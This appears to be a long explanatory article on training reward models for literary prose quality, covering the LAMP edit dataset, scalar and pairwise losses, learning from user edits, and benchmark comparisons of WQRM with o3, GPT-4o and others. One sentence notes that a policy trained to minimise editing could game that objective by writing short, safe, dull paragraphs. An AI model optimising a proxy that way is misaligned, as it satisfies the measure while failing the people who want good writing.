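Cosine similarity is an odd choice for this job because it is symmetric, so cos(u, v) always equals cos(v, u). If the encoder processed the La Conchita draft and the edited version separately, it would produce the same two vectors whichever came first. The head would then produce the same output for both orders, although the right answers are 2 and 1, so the model could do no better than chance.

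The encoder processes the two paragraphs together, as one text with a separator between them, which probably solves the problem. Chakrabarty and colleagues don't explain how the head handles order, so this explanation is an inference. Each token's vector depends on its position and on all the other tokens, including those in the other paragraph, so the draft gets a different vector when it comes first than when it comes second. Training can push the two paragraph vectors together when the first paragraph is better and apart when the second is better. The cosine then encodes which paragraph is better instead of measuring how alike they are.

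Suppose the model converts a cosine of c into a probability of (1 + c) / 2 that the first paragraph is better. With the La Conchita draft first, it might learn to produce a cosine of −0.6. That gives the draft a 20% chance of being better and the edited version 80%, for a penalty of 0.22. With the edited version first, a cosine of +0.6 would give the same penalty. The head has no trainable weights, so the encoder has to do all the comparing, and Chakrabarty and colleagues trained all of the encoder's weights.

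### The large version

The larger models use Llama 3.1 70B, which generates text, so Chakrabarty and colleagues wrote both tasks as prompts for the model to answer in text. One prompt shows the model two paragraphs and asks which is better written. For the La Conchita draft followed by its edited version, the correct reply is `{"preference": "2"}`. The other prompt shows one paragraph and asks for a score, and the correct reply for the edited version is `{"score": "7"}`. Training makes the tokens of the correct reply more likely. To save memory, the researchers used QLoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed in a compressed form and trains a much smaller set of added weights.

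Having the model write its score as text loses information. The prompt asks for a whole number, so the draft's 3.3 presumably becomes 3. The loss function also ignores how far off a wrong answer is. If the model gives the correct score of 7 a probability of 30%, the loss is 1.20, whether the other 70% goes to 6 and 8 or to 1 and 2. Squared error would be far larger in the second case. This may be one reason the scalar Llama model was no better than chance at picking the better of two texts, while the scalar ModernBERT model was one of the best. Chakrabarty and colleagues suggest that the loss function, or training only a small set of added weights, may explain why the Llama models generally did worse.

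Llama can also learn from written reasons, which LAMP doesn't contain because its editors labelled each fault but never explained why one whole paragraph was better than another. The researchers therefore collected five examples from two professional writers, who either compared two paragraphs or assessed one, quoting phrases as evidence. Given these examples, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote rationales for the training data. Researchers call such model-written material "silver" to distinguish it from "gold" material written by people.

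In one rationale, Claude compared two versions of a paragraph about a grieving family. It objected to "a delicate bloom unfurling in the wake of a harsh winter" and sensibly preferred "Marina's mother slowly emerged from her all-consuming grief", but it didn't object to "all-consuming grief", which is also a stock phrase. The rationales give plausible reasons for the editors' preferences, but the editors may have had different ones.

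During training, some models read the rationale along with the paragraphs and produced only the verdict, while others read only the paragraphs and produced both a rationale and a verdict. No model received a rationale during testing.

It's surprising that the first method worked, because a model could get the answer from the rationale and ignore the paragraphs. Claude's rationale about the grieving family, for example, opens by calling paragraph 2 "more concise and direct". The small mathematics model that learned to copy hints failed once researchers removed them. Yet the Llama models that read rationales in training did better, when tested without them, than models trained on verdicts alone, and slightly better than models that had to write rationales. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite earlier work in which explanations made models rely less on misleading cues, but that doesn't explain why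 these models didn't copy the answer.

Training a reward model on written reasons doesn't always help. Wang and colleagues had the people who chose between the answers write down why, so their stated reasons should have been closer to their real ones. The model scored 88.1 on RewardBench when trained to write out the reasons before choosing, but 90.0 when trained only to choose. They suspect that a model learns why one answer is better more effectively by working it out for itself than by studying people's explanations.

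Whitehouse and colleagues had the judge model write its own reasoning, and rewarded it if it then picked the text labelled as better. Chakrabarty and colleagues didn't try this with LAMP, but its pairs would be suitable.

### Comparisons and grades

A pairwise model compares two texts, so it can't evaluate a single revision of the La Conchita paragraph on its own. A developer could compare the revision with the original draft, but the draft scored only 3.3, so a revision that beats it could still be poor.

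With more than two revisions, a pairwise model's preferences may be circular. Suppose revision A is plainer than B, B has more telling detail than C, and C has a better ending than A. The model might prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A because a different quality stood out each time. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) points out that circular preferences make ranking require more comparisons. If they never occurred, a standard sorting method could rank 16 drafts with at most 49 comparisons. Because they sometimes do, a careful developer has to make all 120, or 240 if the model reads each pair in both orders. The same paper notes that pairwise judgements are more easily swayed by superficial traits such as verbosity and tone than scalar scores are.

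A scalar model gives each revision one number, so it can't rank revision A above B, B above C, and C above A. The developer can also compare a revision's score with that of a paragraph written last month, or reject everything that scores below 6.

But a scalar model is affected by noise in the writers' grades. Another writer might have given the edited La Conchita paragraph a 5.5 instead of a 7.0. That would lower the scalar target by 1.5 points, but it wouldn't change the pairwise label as long as both writers preferred the edited version. Some of this noise cancels out over 2,000 examples, since squared error pulls the model towards the average grade for similar paragraphs, but averaging wouldn't remove any tendency of the writers to overrate their own edits.

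Grades can also miss small differences. In the study by Wang and colleagues, people rated each chatbot answer on a five-point scale and then compared the answers in pairs. When two answers had the same helpfulness rating, people still consistently preferred one of them 45.5% of the time. LAMP's ten-point scale is finer, but an editor who improves one sentence in a paragraph may still give the paragraph the same score as before.

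Comparisons, however, don't show how large an improvement is. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that drafts scoring 2 received 10.2 edits on average, while drafts scoring 10 received 2.4. The pairwise label records only that the edited version is better, whether the editor rewrote most of a paragraph or changed two phrases.

### A score learned only from comparisons

Most scalar reward models are trained without grades. From the La Conchita sample, a standard Bradley-Terry model would learn only that the edited version should score higher than the draft. Its predictions depend only on the gap between the two scores. Scores of 3.3 for the draft and 7.0 for the edited version would predict that a judge chooses the edited version 98% of the time, and so would scores of −33.3 and −29.6.

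For this reason *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, warns against treating such a score as an absolute measure. Wang and colleagues' best Bradley-Terry model scored the answers in RewardBench between −33.5 and 2.7. A score of 2 from that model means little without the scores of other answers to the same prompt. The scores from their models trained on ratings mostly stayed within the raters' range of 0 to 4, where 4 means perfectly helpful.

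LAMP would be especially hard to use with a Bradley-Terry model. Chess ratings can compare two players who have never played each other because they have opponents in common. A LAMP edit compares a paragraph only with its own draft, so no chain of comparisons connects the La Conchita paragraph to the one about the grieving family. A Bradley-Terry model would have to connect them through shared features, such as clichés. The grades connect them more directly, because each writer scored at least 23 paragraphs and the researchers put all the writers' scores on one scale.

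Wang and colleagues included the size of an improvement in Bradley-Terry training by multiplying the penalty for each pair by the strength of people's preference, from 1 for "slightly better" to 3 for "much better". This raised the model's RewardBench score from 91.5 to 92.7, close to the 93.0 of a model trained on helpfulness ratings. With LAMP, a developer could multiply the penalty by the difference between the two grades, which is 3.7 for La Conchita. Chakrabarty and colleagues didn't train a Bradley-Terry model on LAMP, so nobody knows how one would compare with WQRM.

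*A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) found a much bigger advantage for models trained on ratings, though the advantage was smaller when the starting model was stronger. Neither study was about prose style, but both suggest that ratings are worth collecting despite their noise.

A score learned from comparisons can have fixed limits. Whitehouse and colleagues trained a judge to read one text at a time and write a score from 0 to 10, and rewarded it when it gave the better text of a pair the higher score. But this training doesn't define how good a text must be to get a 7.

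### Why training on both might help

Grades and comparisons have different weaknesses, so a model might learn more from both than from either alone. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (Zangooei, Robati Shirzad et al., 2026) offers a theory of when this works. It starts from the problem that separately graded texts usually differ in many ways. If the La Conchita draft scores 3.3 and a paragraph about a wedding scores 6.5, the model might learn to favor writing about weddings over writing about rain. In a pairwise example, both versions are about the rain, so the model has to learn the preference from what the editor changed.

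The theory depends on how sharply the penalty rises when a parameter moves away from its best value. Take a single parameter, and suppose that scalar examples alone would set it to s and pairwise examples alone would set it to p. If the two kinds of example have equal weight, training on both together sets the parameter to

(a × s + b × p) / (a + b),

where a is the sharpness of the scalar penalty and b is the sharpness of the pairwise penalty. The formula treats both penalties as simple U-shaped curves, which is only an approximation.

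Suppose one parameter controls how much a cliché lowers the score. Training on the grades alone would set it to 1, with a sharpness of only 1 because so much else varies between paragraphs. Training on the pairs alone would set it to 3, with a sharpness of 9. Joint training gives (1 × 1 + 9 × 3) / 10, or 2.8, which is close to the value from the pairs. Suppose another parameter controls how much a rainy setting raises the score. The setting is the same in both versions of a pair, so b is 0 and joint training uses the value from the grades. Some developers instead train two models separately and average their parameters, which would put both parameters halfway between the two models' values, even where the pairs contain no information.

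According to this theory, joint training should work well when the pairs come from the same texts as the single-text labels and differ only in the quality that matters. To test this, Zangooei and colleagues took texts that met or failed a criterion and had a model write an alternative that should get the opposite label. They kept a pair only if a second model confirmed the label whichever text came first. Across six yes-or-no criteria, a small judge trained on both kinds of example averaged 90.4 out of 100, against 87.9 for one trained only on single texts. Both judges read one text at a time in the test, so training on pairs had improved the model's judgement of single texts.

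LAMP meets the first condition, since its grades and pairs come from the same paragraphs. It only partly meets the second. The La Conchita editor removed a cliché, changed a verb form and split sentences in one pass, and the label doesn't show which change mattered. Editors sometimes changed the meaning as well.

LAMP's scalar examples already include both versions of every paragraph. A scalar model is trained on the La Conchita draft with a 3.3 and a nearly identical text with a 7.0, so it can learn from the contrast even though the two are not presented together. In the study by Zangooei and colleagues, the judge trained only on single texts was never shown the alternatives. The pairs should therefore add less to WQRM, and the combined ModernBERT model beat the scalar one only narrowly on Chakrabarty and colleagues' benchmark.

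The scalar penalties may also have outweighed the pairwise ones, limiting what the pairs could add. If the model starts by scoring both La Conchita versions at 5.5, the scalar penalties are 4.84 and 2.25, while a 50/50 guess on a pairwise example has a penalty of only 0.69. Chakrabarty and colleagues don't report whether they adjusted for this difference. If they didn't, the grades probably influenced the combined model more than the comparisons did.

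Developers can avoid balancing the penalties by training in stages. Wang and colleagues trained a model on ratings first and then on comparisons, giving more weight to strong preferences. It scored 93.7 on RewardBench, compared with 93.0 for ratings alone and 92.7 for comparisons alone. The second stage could add new information because people had rated the answers and then compared them directly. LAMP's editors never made a separate comparison, and its pairwise labels are based on the assumption that every edit was an improvement.

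## What an edit tells a learner about preference, target text and cost

Suppose an editor cuts the overwritten bakery opening down to "Martha locked the bakery for the last time." WQRM's pairwise training would treat this edit as a preference for the short version over the long one. A developer could also use the short version as a target text and train a model to write it, or could measure the edit's cost, 12 of the draft's 20 words deleted, and conclude that the draft was poor.

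*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) works out when it is best to learn from an edit as a preference, as a target text or as a cost. It considers a writing assistant whose users edit the emails and summaries it drafts because they need the results. LAMP's editors were paid to edit, but the data have the same form: an instruction, a draft and an edited version.

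### One edit, three objectives

To use the edited version as a target, a developer trains the policy π to imitate it, by maximising the average over all edits of

log π(edited text).

The draft doesn't appear in this formula, so the policy learns nothing about what the editor removed. Imitation also copies any flaws the editor left in. If the editor had cut only the "bittersweet symphony", the policy would learn to write "The silence was deafening as Martha locked the bakery for the last time."

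Treating the edit as a preference is safer here, because it assumes only that the edited version is better than the draft. Misra and colleagues use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which maximises the average of

log P(edited preferred to draft),

where DPO calculates P from how much more or less likely training has made each text. In the half-finished edit, both versions open with the deafening silence. A language model gives the same probability to the same opening words, so they cancel out and the policy learns only from what follows them.

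The cost is usually the Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns the draft into the edited version. Counted in words, it is 12 for the bakery edit. A developer trains a cost model f by minimising the average of

(f(draft) − edit distance)²,

and then trains the policy to write texts with a low predicted cost, plus the usual drift penalty. The policy would tend to find texts whose cost f underestimates. To guard against this, Misra and colleagues take all the cost models that fit the data about equally well and use the highest prediction for each text. They analysed this method but never ran it, because finding the highest prediction is impractical for large models.

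### From edits to the Bradley-Terry rule

DPO assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry formula, which describes a judge comparing two finished texts. Berger, Exel and colleagues (2024) point out in *Post-edits Are Preferences Too* that an editor instead starts with one text and creates the other to improve on it. Misra and colleagues show that users' edits can still follow the formula if they satisfy a condition the paper calls the balance equation.

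Let q(A → B) be the probability that a user who receives text A turns it into text B, and let c(A) be the average amount of editing that users do to A. As with any reward under a drift penalty, the best policy π\* reweights the starting model π₀, here with low cost in place of high reward:

π\*(A) = π₀(A) × e^(−c(A)/β) / Z,

where β is the price of drift and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The balance equation requires that, for any two texts,

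q(A → B) / q(B → A) = π\*(B) / π\*(A).

If the best policy would write B four times as often as A, then users given A must change it to B four times as often as users given B change it to A.

Now take a pair of texts from the data without knowing which was the draft. Either the model wrote A and the user turned it into B, or the model wrote B and the user turned it into A. The probability that B is the edited version is

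P = π₀(A) q(A → B) / [π₀(A) q(A → B) + π₀(B) q(B → A)].

The balance equation allows π\*(B) to replace q(A → B) and π\*(A) to replace q(B → A), since only their ratio matters:

P = π₀(A) π\*(B) / [π₀(A) π\*(B) + π₀(B) π\*(A)].

After substituting the formula for π\*, every term contains π₀(A) × π₀(B) / Z. This cancels, leaving

P = e^(−c(B)/β) / [e^(−c(B)/β) + e^(−c(A)/β)] = sigmoid((c(A) − c(B)) / β).

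That is the Bradley-Terry formula, with −c/β as the strength of each text. The paper's main text omits the division by β in this last step, though the appendix includes it. The omission changes the probability unless β is 1. Suppose users change 60% of A and 20% of B on average, and β is 0.1. The correct formula gives B a 98% chance of being the edited version, while the formula without β gives 60%.

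The balance equation is convenient but not very realistic. Because π\* contains π₀, the equation holds only if users favour text that the original model was already likely to write. Suppose the model is a million times as likely to write a stock phrase as the fresh line an editor replaces it with, which is plausible for a ten-word line. If the stock phrase has a cost of 1, the fresh line has a cost of 0 and β is 0.1, the equation implies that users turn the fresh line into the stock phrase about 45 times as often as the reverse. A smaller β would fix this pair, but the same β has to work for every pair.

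Misra and colleagues construct a small example to prove that the equation can hold. In it, users choose the one best text with some extra probability and otherwise pick a text at random. Professional editors don't choose text this way. LAMP's most valuable edits, which add details the model would almost never have written, fit the assumption worst. The pairs can still be useful for training, but the theory's guarantee probably doesn't apply to them.

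### When each method needs the least data

With more edits, imitation brings the policy closer to the average edited text, which may fall short of the ideal. The gap depends on how often users reach the ideal text in one edit. If they do so at least 80% of the time for every draft, at most 20% of the distance between the starting model and the best policy remains. If they do so only 20% of the time, as much as 80% can remain, and collecting more edits of the same drafts won't remove it. Imitation therefore needs the least data when users reach the ideal text in one edit.

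A developer can get closer by collecting edits of the retrained model's drafts and training again. With the 20% figure, three rounds would leave at most 51% of the original distance (0.8³) if each round had enough edits. Collecting new edits for each round is expensive when the editors are professionals.

Preference learning can use partial edits, because the edited text only has to be better than the draft. It does need pairs that cover the choices the trained policy will face. If every draft in the data opened with the weather, the edits might teach the policy to describe rain better, but they would teach it little about whether to open with dialogue. Preference learning therefore needs the least data when the edits are partial but the texts are varied.

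Cost learning works best when a few simple features determine the cost, as when a user always deletes emojis and closing lines. It also requires the starting model to sometimes write what the best policy would write. Literary prose meets both conditions poorly. To illustrate the second condition, suppose the starting model writes a certain text once in 1,000 attempts and the best policy would write it half the time. That text alone makes the cost-learning part of the data requirement about 250 times as large as it would be if the two policies matched.

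These results show how many edits are enough for a method to succeed, but it may need far fewer. They suggest which method to try first but don't prove that it will perform best.

### Tests with simulated editors

The experiments build on *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024), which set an assistant the goal of minimising total editing over 200 tasks. The assistant summarised documents or wrote emails from notes, and GPT-4 played the user, with a hidden preference for each type of document, such as bullet points for Wikipedia pages. GPT-4 changed every draft when simply asked to edit, even drafts that already met the preference, so the researchers had it check each draft against the preference first.

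Gao and colleagues adapted the assistant without retraining it. After each substantial edit, a language model described what the user seemed to want, and the assistant used descriptions from similar earlier tasks to write its next draft. The best versions reduced editing by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails. In a small check, three people reviewed some of the summaries and left 60% unchanged, compared with 76.7% of summaries written by an assistant given the true preference. But the researchers had told these people which preferences to apply.

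Misra and colleagues used the same tasks to train a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 20,000 edited summaries and 10,000 edited emails. Another language model, Qwen 3 32B, made all the edits. It acted either as a strong editor, which applied every hidden preference for the type of document being edited, or as a weak editor, which applied only a random selection of them. The tests always used the strong editor. The table shows the average number of word-level changes per word of the draft, so lower is better.

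| Training method | Summaries, strong editor in training | Summaries, weak editor in training | Emails, strong editor in training | Emails, weak editor in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preference (DPO) | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Combined losses | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Switching between policies | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

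Imitation on summaries worked well with the strong editor and hardly at all with the weak one, as the theory predicts. Preference learning beat imitation with the weak editor on both tasks, although on summaries the difference was smaller than the variation between runs. The theory doesn't explain why preference learning with the strong editor produced worse summaries than no training did. One likely cause is that the DPO policies tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit. The researchers cut off the repetition after 200 characters, but what remained would still have needed editing.

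Training on the sum of the imitation and preference objectives gave by far the best summaries, but on emails with the weak editor it was barely better than no training. Misra and colleagues suspect they balanced the two objectives poorly, since the setting that did best on held-out edits may not have been the one that would reduce editing most.

Their alternative was to train separate policies by imitation, preference and the combined objective, then switch between them during use. After trying each policy once, the system picks the one with the lowest score, which is its average amount of editing so far minus a bonus that is larger for rarely tried policies. Only this switching step learns from cost in the experiments. The researchers judged each method by its largest shortfall from the best method in any of the four settings. Switching had the smallest, at 0.159, just below the combined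 objective at 0.161. With a different language model as the test editor, the figures were 0.086 and 0.096. Switching also has to try worse policies on some tasks, and on emails with the strong editor it did slightly worse on average than every policy it could choose.

A simulated editor made all the edits in these experiments. Fatigue didn't affect its edits, and it followed a short written list of preferences such as "bullet points, parallel structure, brief". Many of these preferences concern format or tone, which a model can pick up from a few examples. The results are decent evidence that the methods have different strengths, but they only weakly indicate which would work best on edits like LAMP's.

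### Tests with human edits

Professionals routinely correct machine translations, so translation offers evidence from real edits. Berger and colleagues trained a model on 7,000 edited German translations and 9,290 Russian ones. Before training, the model could hardly translate into Russian and often translated its instructions instead. It scored 65 out of 100 on an automatic measure of quality. Preference training alone raised the score to 73, and imitation alone raised it to 94. Imitation followed by a combined objective raised it to 95, slightly above the score of the human edits.

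Preference training makes the better of two texts more likely relative to the worse one, but not necessarily likely in absolute terms. A model that would almost never write the editor's version therefore has to learn to write it first. In German, where the model was already competent, preference training alone did about as well as imitation.

Edits also go out of date. *StalePO* (Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues, 2026) used edits of older systems' translations to try to improve a newer model that was already better than most of the edited versions. Editors correct a draft instead of starting again, so the edited version keeps much of the draft's wording and structure. On English-to-Hindi translation, imitating the edits raised the share of segments that passed all seven quality checks by only 1.8 percentage points, and DPO made no real difference. The paper's method raised it by 14.9 points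 according to an LLM judge and 13.8 according to professional translators. This method makes both the old draft and its edit less likely, the draft more so, and penalises the model if its own earlier answer becomes less likely.

LAMP's drafts come from models released in 2024, so the same problem could arise. A current model might learn little from imitating an edited GPT-4o paragraph, even if the edit still correctly shows which phrase is better.

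Some evidence favors edits over ordinary comparisons. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) reports that 277 pairs of original and fully rewritten answers trained a model better than ranked pairs of separate answers did. Splitting the rewrites into 1,303 single steps and training on those too brought only a small gain that wasn't statistically significant. LAMP's editing software recorded every change in order, so a developer could split the edits the same way, but probably wouldn't gain much.

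### Why the amount of editing is a weak measure of quality

Edit distance is a weak substitute for editors' quality grades, because poor drafts don't reliably need more editing. Across LAMP, Chakrabarty and colleagues found a correlation of only −0.31 between the number of characters changed and the draft's score. If both follow roughly bell-shaped distributions, the more heavily edited of two random paragraphs has the lower score about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

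This can be true even though drafts rated 2 averaged 10.2 edits and drafts rated 10 averaged 2.4. The averages don't show how much the amount of editing varies among drafts with the same score. They also compare drafts near the two ends of the scale, while most pairs of drafts are much closer in quality.

Some of the variation in the amount of editing comes from the editors. When three writers edited the same 50 paragraphs, one made 9.4 edits per paragraph and the others 6.0 and 6.3. The gap between the highest and lowest is nearly half the gap between drafts rated 2 and drafts rated 10. Chakrabarty and colleagues adjusted the scores for each writer's habits but don't report doing the same for edit distance, so the correlation might be stronger with that adjustment. Editors of translations differ too. In *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026), specialists in language technology made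 substantially more changes than people from the translation community, who may have been following the profession's editing guidelines.

The kind of fault an edit corrects also affects what the edit shows about a draft's quality. Better LAMP drafts received fewer edits for clichés and awkward wording, but about as many for needless exposition and missing detail as weaker drafts did, so an editor may still find much to add to a good paragraph.

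Even for a single fault, the number of words changed depends on how the writer fixes it. Three writers objected to the numbers "glaring back at me like an unsolvable riddle". One shortened the phrase, which took 7 word changes, another deleted it, which took 10, and the third replaced it with an image of numbers racing upwards, which took 11. The draft was equally bad each time. *MLQE-PE* (2020), a dataset of edited translations, includes a poor translation that an editor fixed by replacing one word and a highly rated one that an editor changed heavily.

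Edit distance isn't a reliable measure of effort either. *MindCopilot* (2026) notes that counting characters gives a factual correction the same weight as a trivial change of the same length. Devatine and Abraham (2024), in *Assessing Human Editing Effort on LLM-Generated Texts via Compression-Based Edit Distance*, found that standard measures often misjudge large changes such as moving a block of text. Their compression-based measure tracked editing time closely. A better measure of effort would help a company that wants to save its users time, but it still wouldn't reliably show how bad the original text was, because an editor can delete a terrible sentence in a second and spend ten minutes on one word of a good one.

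A policy trained to minimise editing could also learn to write short, safe paragraphs that give an editor little to change. A sentence like "Martha locked the bakery" would need little editing, but a whole story written that way would be dull.

LAMP's explicit scores avoid some of these problems because the editors judged each paragraph's quality directly. The scores are noisy, but they also cover the edited versions, which have no edit distance because nobody edited them again. Assuming a distance of zero would treat every edited version as perfect, but the edited rainstorm paragraph scored only 7.0. A developer training a policy to imitate LAMP's edits could select only the highest-scoring edited versions as examples and use the rest as comparisons.

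## How closely the trained rewards match expert judgement

Chakrabarty and colleagues tested WQRM by giving it pairs of texts and counting how often it picked the better one, so random guessing would score 50%. Their test, the Writing Quality Benchmark (WQ), combines 4,729 pairs from five datasets, including two in which nobody had compared the texts.

### Who decided which text was better

| Dataset | Texts compared | Who decided which was better | Pairs |
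|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Mirror | A published author's paragraph and an AI imitation | Nobody: the author's counts as better | 1,120 |
| Art or Artifice | A *New Yorker* story and three AI stories | Three experts | 144 |
| LAMP test set | An AI draft, an AI-edited version and a writer-edited version | Three experts | 1,206 |
| Style Mimic | A published author's passage and an MFA student's imitation | Nobody: the author's counts as better | 300 |
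| LM Arena | Two AI responses | Users of a website | 1,959 |

For Synthetic Mirror, the researchers took 280 paragraphs of *New Yorker* fiction by writers such as Alice Munro and Jhumpa Lahiri. For each paragraph, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both wrote a new one in the author's style from a summary of the original. For Style Mimic, MFA students read 20 samples by an author such as Haruki Murakami or Zadie Smith, then tried to recreate another of the author's passages from a description of it. The paper lists both datasets as labelled by experts, but the labels are only assumptions about who writes better.

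In one Style Mimic pair, Cheryl Strayed describes her dying mother's eyes: "They were the bluest thing in the room, perhaps in all of Duluth." The student compares them to "a frozen lake, contrasting the dull wash of beige and gray" around them. Strayed's version is plainer and stranger, and most editors would probably choose it. But the student also wrote "The sky lived inside my mother", which some readers might prefer to anything in the original. The assumption that the original is better is reasonable on average, since the students were writing in someone else's voice, but it leaves open how many times expert readers would prefer the student's version.

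There is better evidence for comparisons between human and AI writing. In Chakrabarty and colleagues' study of AI models that imitate famous authors, MFA-trained readers chose a trained writer's excerpt over a prompted AI model's about 73% of the time. Award-winning authors would presumably have done better still, so the Synthetic Mirror labels are probably mostly right. But such labels wouldn't be reliable for every AI text, because when the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on an author's books, the same readers chose the AI excerpt about 58% of the time. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, a companion paper, reports 82.7% for the human writers and 62% for the fine-tuned AI, which are the figures that majority votes of three such readers would give.

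The benchmark also has only 3,344 different comparisons, because every pair outside LM Arena appears twice, once in each order. Style Mimic has 150 of them and Art or Artifice has 72, so luck alone could easily move a judge's score by 8 points on Style Mimic and 10 on Art or Artifice.

### The results

Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) reported these percentages of pairs on which each judge agreed with the label. The combined WQRM was trained on both comparisons and grades. Skywork is a general-purpose reward model, and o3 is an OpenAI reasoning model.

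| Judge | Synthetic Mirror | Art or Artifice | LAMP | Style Mimic | LM Arena | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WQRM, combined | 99.8 | 80.6 | 72.6 | 67.3 | 51.0 | 74.3 |
| WQRM, scalar only | 100.0 | 80.6 | 76.1 | 59.3 | 51.0 | 73.4 |
| WQRM, pairwise only | 99.5 | 54.2 | 71.2 | 67.0 | 46.8 | 67.7 |
| Best Llama WQRM | 100.0 | 80.5 | 74.9 | 43.0 | 52.8 | 70.2 |
| Pangram AI detector | 100.0 | 72.6 | 56.5 | 47.3 | 48.4 | 65.0 |
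| o3 | 67.7 | 85.4 | 41.4 | 67.5 | 59.6 | 64.3 |
| Skywork | 90.3 | 68.1 | 54.2 | 34.0 | 55.8 | 60.5 |
| GPT-4o with five examples | 39.5 | 68.8 | 40.3 | 67.3 | 55.5 | 54.3 |
| GPT-4o | 7.5 | 56.2 | 37.8 | 47.7 | 55.4 | 40.9 |

GPT-4o's 7.5% on Synthetic Mirror is far too low to come from guessing. The model must be telling human and AI text apart well and then choosing the AI text, since reversing its answers would give a score of 92.5%. GPT-4o also scores below chance on LAMP, as do o3 and the other prompted models, so these judges tend to prefer the versions that experts liked less.

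Giving GPT-4o five examples raised its overall score from 40.9% to 54.3%, and adding more didn't raise it further. Skywork scores 93% on RewardBench, the general test of reward models, but only 60.5% here, so skill at recognising helpful answers evidently doesn't carry over well to judging prose.

Training on both grades and comparisons gave the best overall score, but only slightly higher than training on grades alone. The combined model scored 8 points higher on Style Mimic, or about 12 comparisons, and 3.5 points lower on LAMP. The pairwise-only model did much worse on Art or Artifice, where the stories are at least 1,500 words long. It was trained on pairs of paragraphs of 150 to 400 words, but here it processed two whole stories together. The scalar model processes each story separately, which may be why it did better.

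### Where WQRM's lead comes from

The overall score is a plain average of the five datasets, so the 72 comparisons in Art or Artifice count as much as the 1,959 in LM Arena. Weighting each dataset by its number of pairs gives WQRM 70.0% and o3 58.2%. WQRM's lead survives that change, but it depends heavily on which datasets count:

| Datasets averaged | WQRM | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 74.3 | 64.3 |
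| Without Synthetic Mirror | 67.9 | 63.5 |
| Without Synthetic Mirror or LAMP | 66.3 | 70.8 |

These averages are calculated from the published scores. Synthetic Mirror could reasonably be left out, because its labels are assumed and an AI detector can get them all right. LAMP could also reasonably be left out, because WQRM trained on other paragraphs from the same project, which the same models wrote and the same group of writers edited. The other judges had no such training.

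But LAMP also supplies 603 of the benchmark's 675 distinct expert comparisons. Without it, o3's lead comes from 72 expert comparisons, a dataset with assumed labels, and votes by website users. The averages show that WQRM is much better than o3 at the task it was trained for, and that this advantage hasn't clearly carried over to other writing. With so few expert comparisons outside LAMP, they can't show which model is the better judge overall.

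LM Arena is where WQRM does worst. With 1,959 comparisons, luck would rarely move a score by more than about 2 points, so 51.0% is no better than guessing and o3's 59.6% is a real, if modest, success. (The paper's text says DeepSeek-R1 did best on this dataset, with 57%, but its table gives o3 the higher score.)

Chakrabarty and colleagues suggest that the crowd's votes are noisy and reflect a broader range of tastes. That would limit every judge's score, but it doesn't explain why o3 did better than WQRM. WQRM probably did worse partly because it was trained without the writing instructions, so it didn't learn to detect when a polished response ignored the request, which users would care about. It may also have learned preferences that the crowd doesn't share. A developer who wants expert taste might not mind that, but would still need evidence that WQRM can rank unedited AI texts, which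 LM Arena doesn't provide.

### Quality or AI detection

WQRM learned from pairs in which the worse text was an AI draft and the better one was the same draft with some of the AI style removed. It may have learned to recognise good prose, or only prose that sounds less like AI.

A judge that detected AI text perfectly but knew nothing else about writing would score 100% on Synthetic Mirror, and 50% on Style Mimic and LM Arena, where both texts have the same kind of author. In Art or Artifice, half of the possible pairs compare the human story with an AI one. (The paper says a quarter, but one human story and three AI stories make six pairs, three of which include the human story.) If the experts always preferred the human story, the judge would score 75%. Assuming it scored 50% on LAMP, where every text began as an AI draft, its overall score would be 65%, the same as Pangram's.

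WQRM's overall score is 9.3 points higher than Pangram's. More than three quarters of that gap comes from LAMP, where WQRM leads by 16.1 points, and Style Mimic, where it leads by 20.0.

The LAMP result shows that WQRM has learned something Pangram hasn't, but not that it can judge individual sentences. Based on the experts' average ranks, a rule that always put the writer's edit first, the AI's edit second and the draft last would score roughly 80%. WQRM could therefore reach 72.6% by detecting signs of editing, such as fewer stock phrases and less explanation, without distinguishing good edits from mediocre ones.

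Style Mimic is better evidence because it contains no AI text, so detecting AI shouldn't help. The AI detector Pangram scored 47.3% on it, while WQRM preferred the published author 67.3% of the time. WQRM may have applied what it learned from LAMP to human prose. For example, the student imitating Strayed names the "stoic, quiet heroism" in the mother's eyes and then explains it in two more sentences, and LAMP's editors often cut that kind of explanation. Noticing this in a person's writing is a judgement of quality, even if a narrow one.

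However, learning from LAMP's edits doesn't reliably teach a model to prefer published authors to students. Chakrabarty and colleagues trained seven Llama models on the same edits, and only one scored above 50% on Style Mimic. The best Llama model overall scored 43.0% there, although it matched the smaller WQRM on Synthetic Mirror and slightly beat it on LAMP. GPT-4o with five examples also did as well as WQRM on Style Mimic.

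Evidence from comparisons between AI texts is even weaker. If WQRM got all 36 human-AI comparisons in Art or Artifice right, it got 22 of the 36 AI-AI comparisons right, and random guessing would do at least that well about one time in eight. On LM Arena, WQRM performed at chance. The most encouraging result is from a separate test, in which experts comparing AI drafts with AI revisions agreed with WQRM 66% of the time.

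### Tests against other expert judgements

*Death of the Novel(ty)* (Saakyan, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared WQRM with professional writers on new material. The writers read 50 passages of *New Yorker* fiction and 50 by two versions of OLMo, an open AI model. They judged whether selected phrases were original, made sense on their own and fitted their context, and a phrase counted as creative if it met all three criteria. "That's the bottom of the heart, where blood gathers" was judged creative. OLMo's phrase about a thread of trust woven from spoken words didn't fit its context, and the writer who marked it complained of mixed metaphors.

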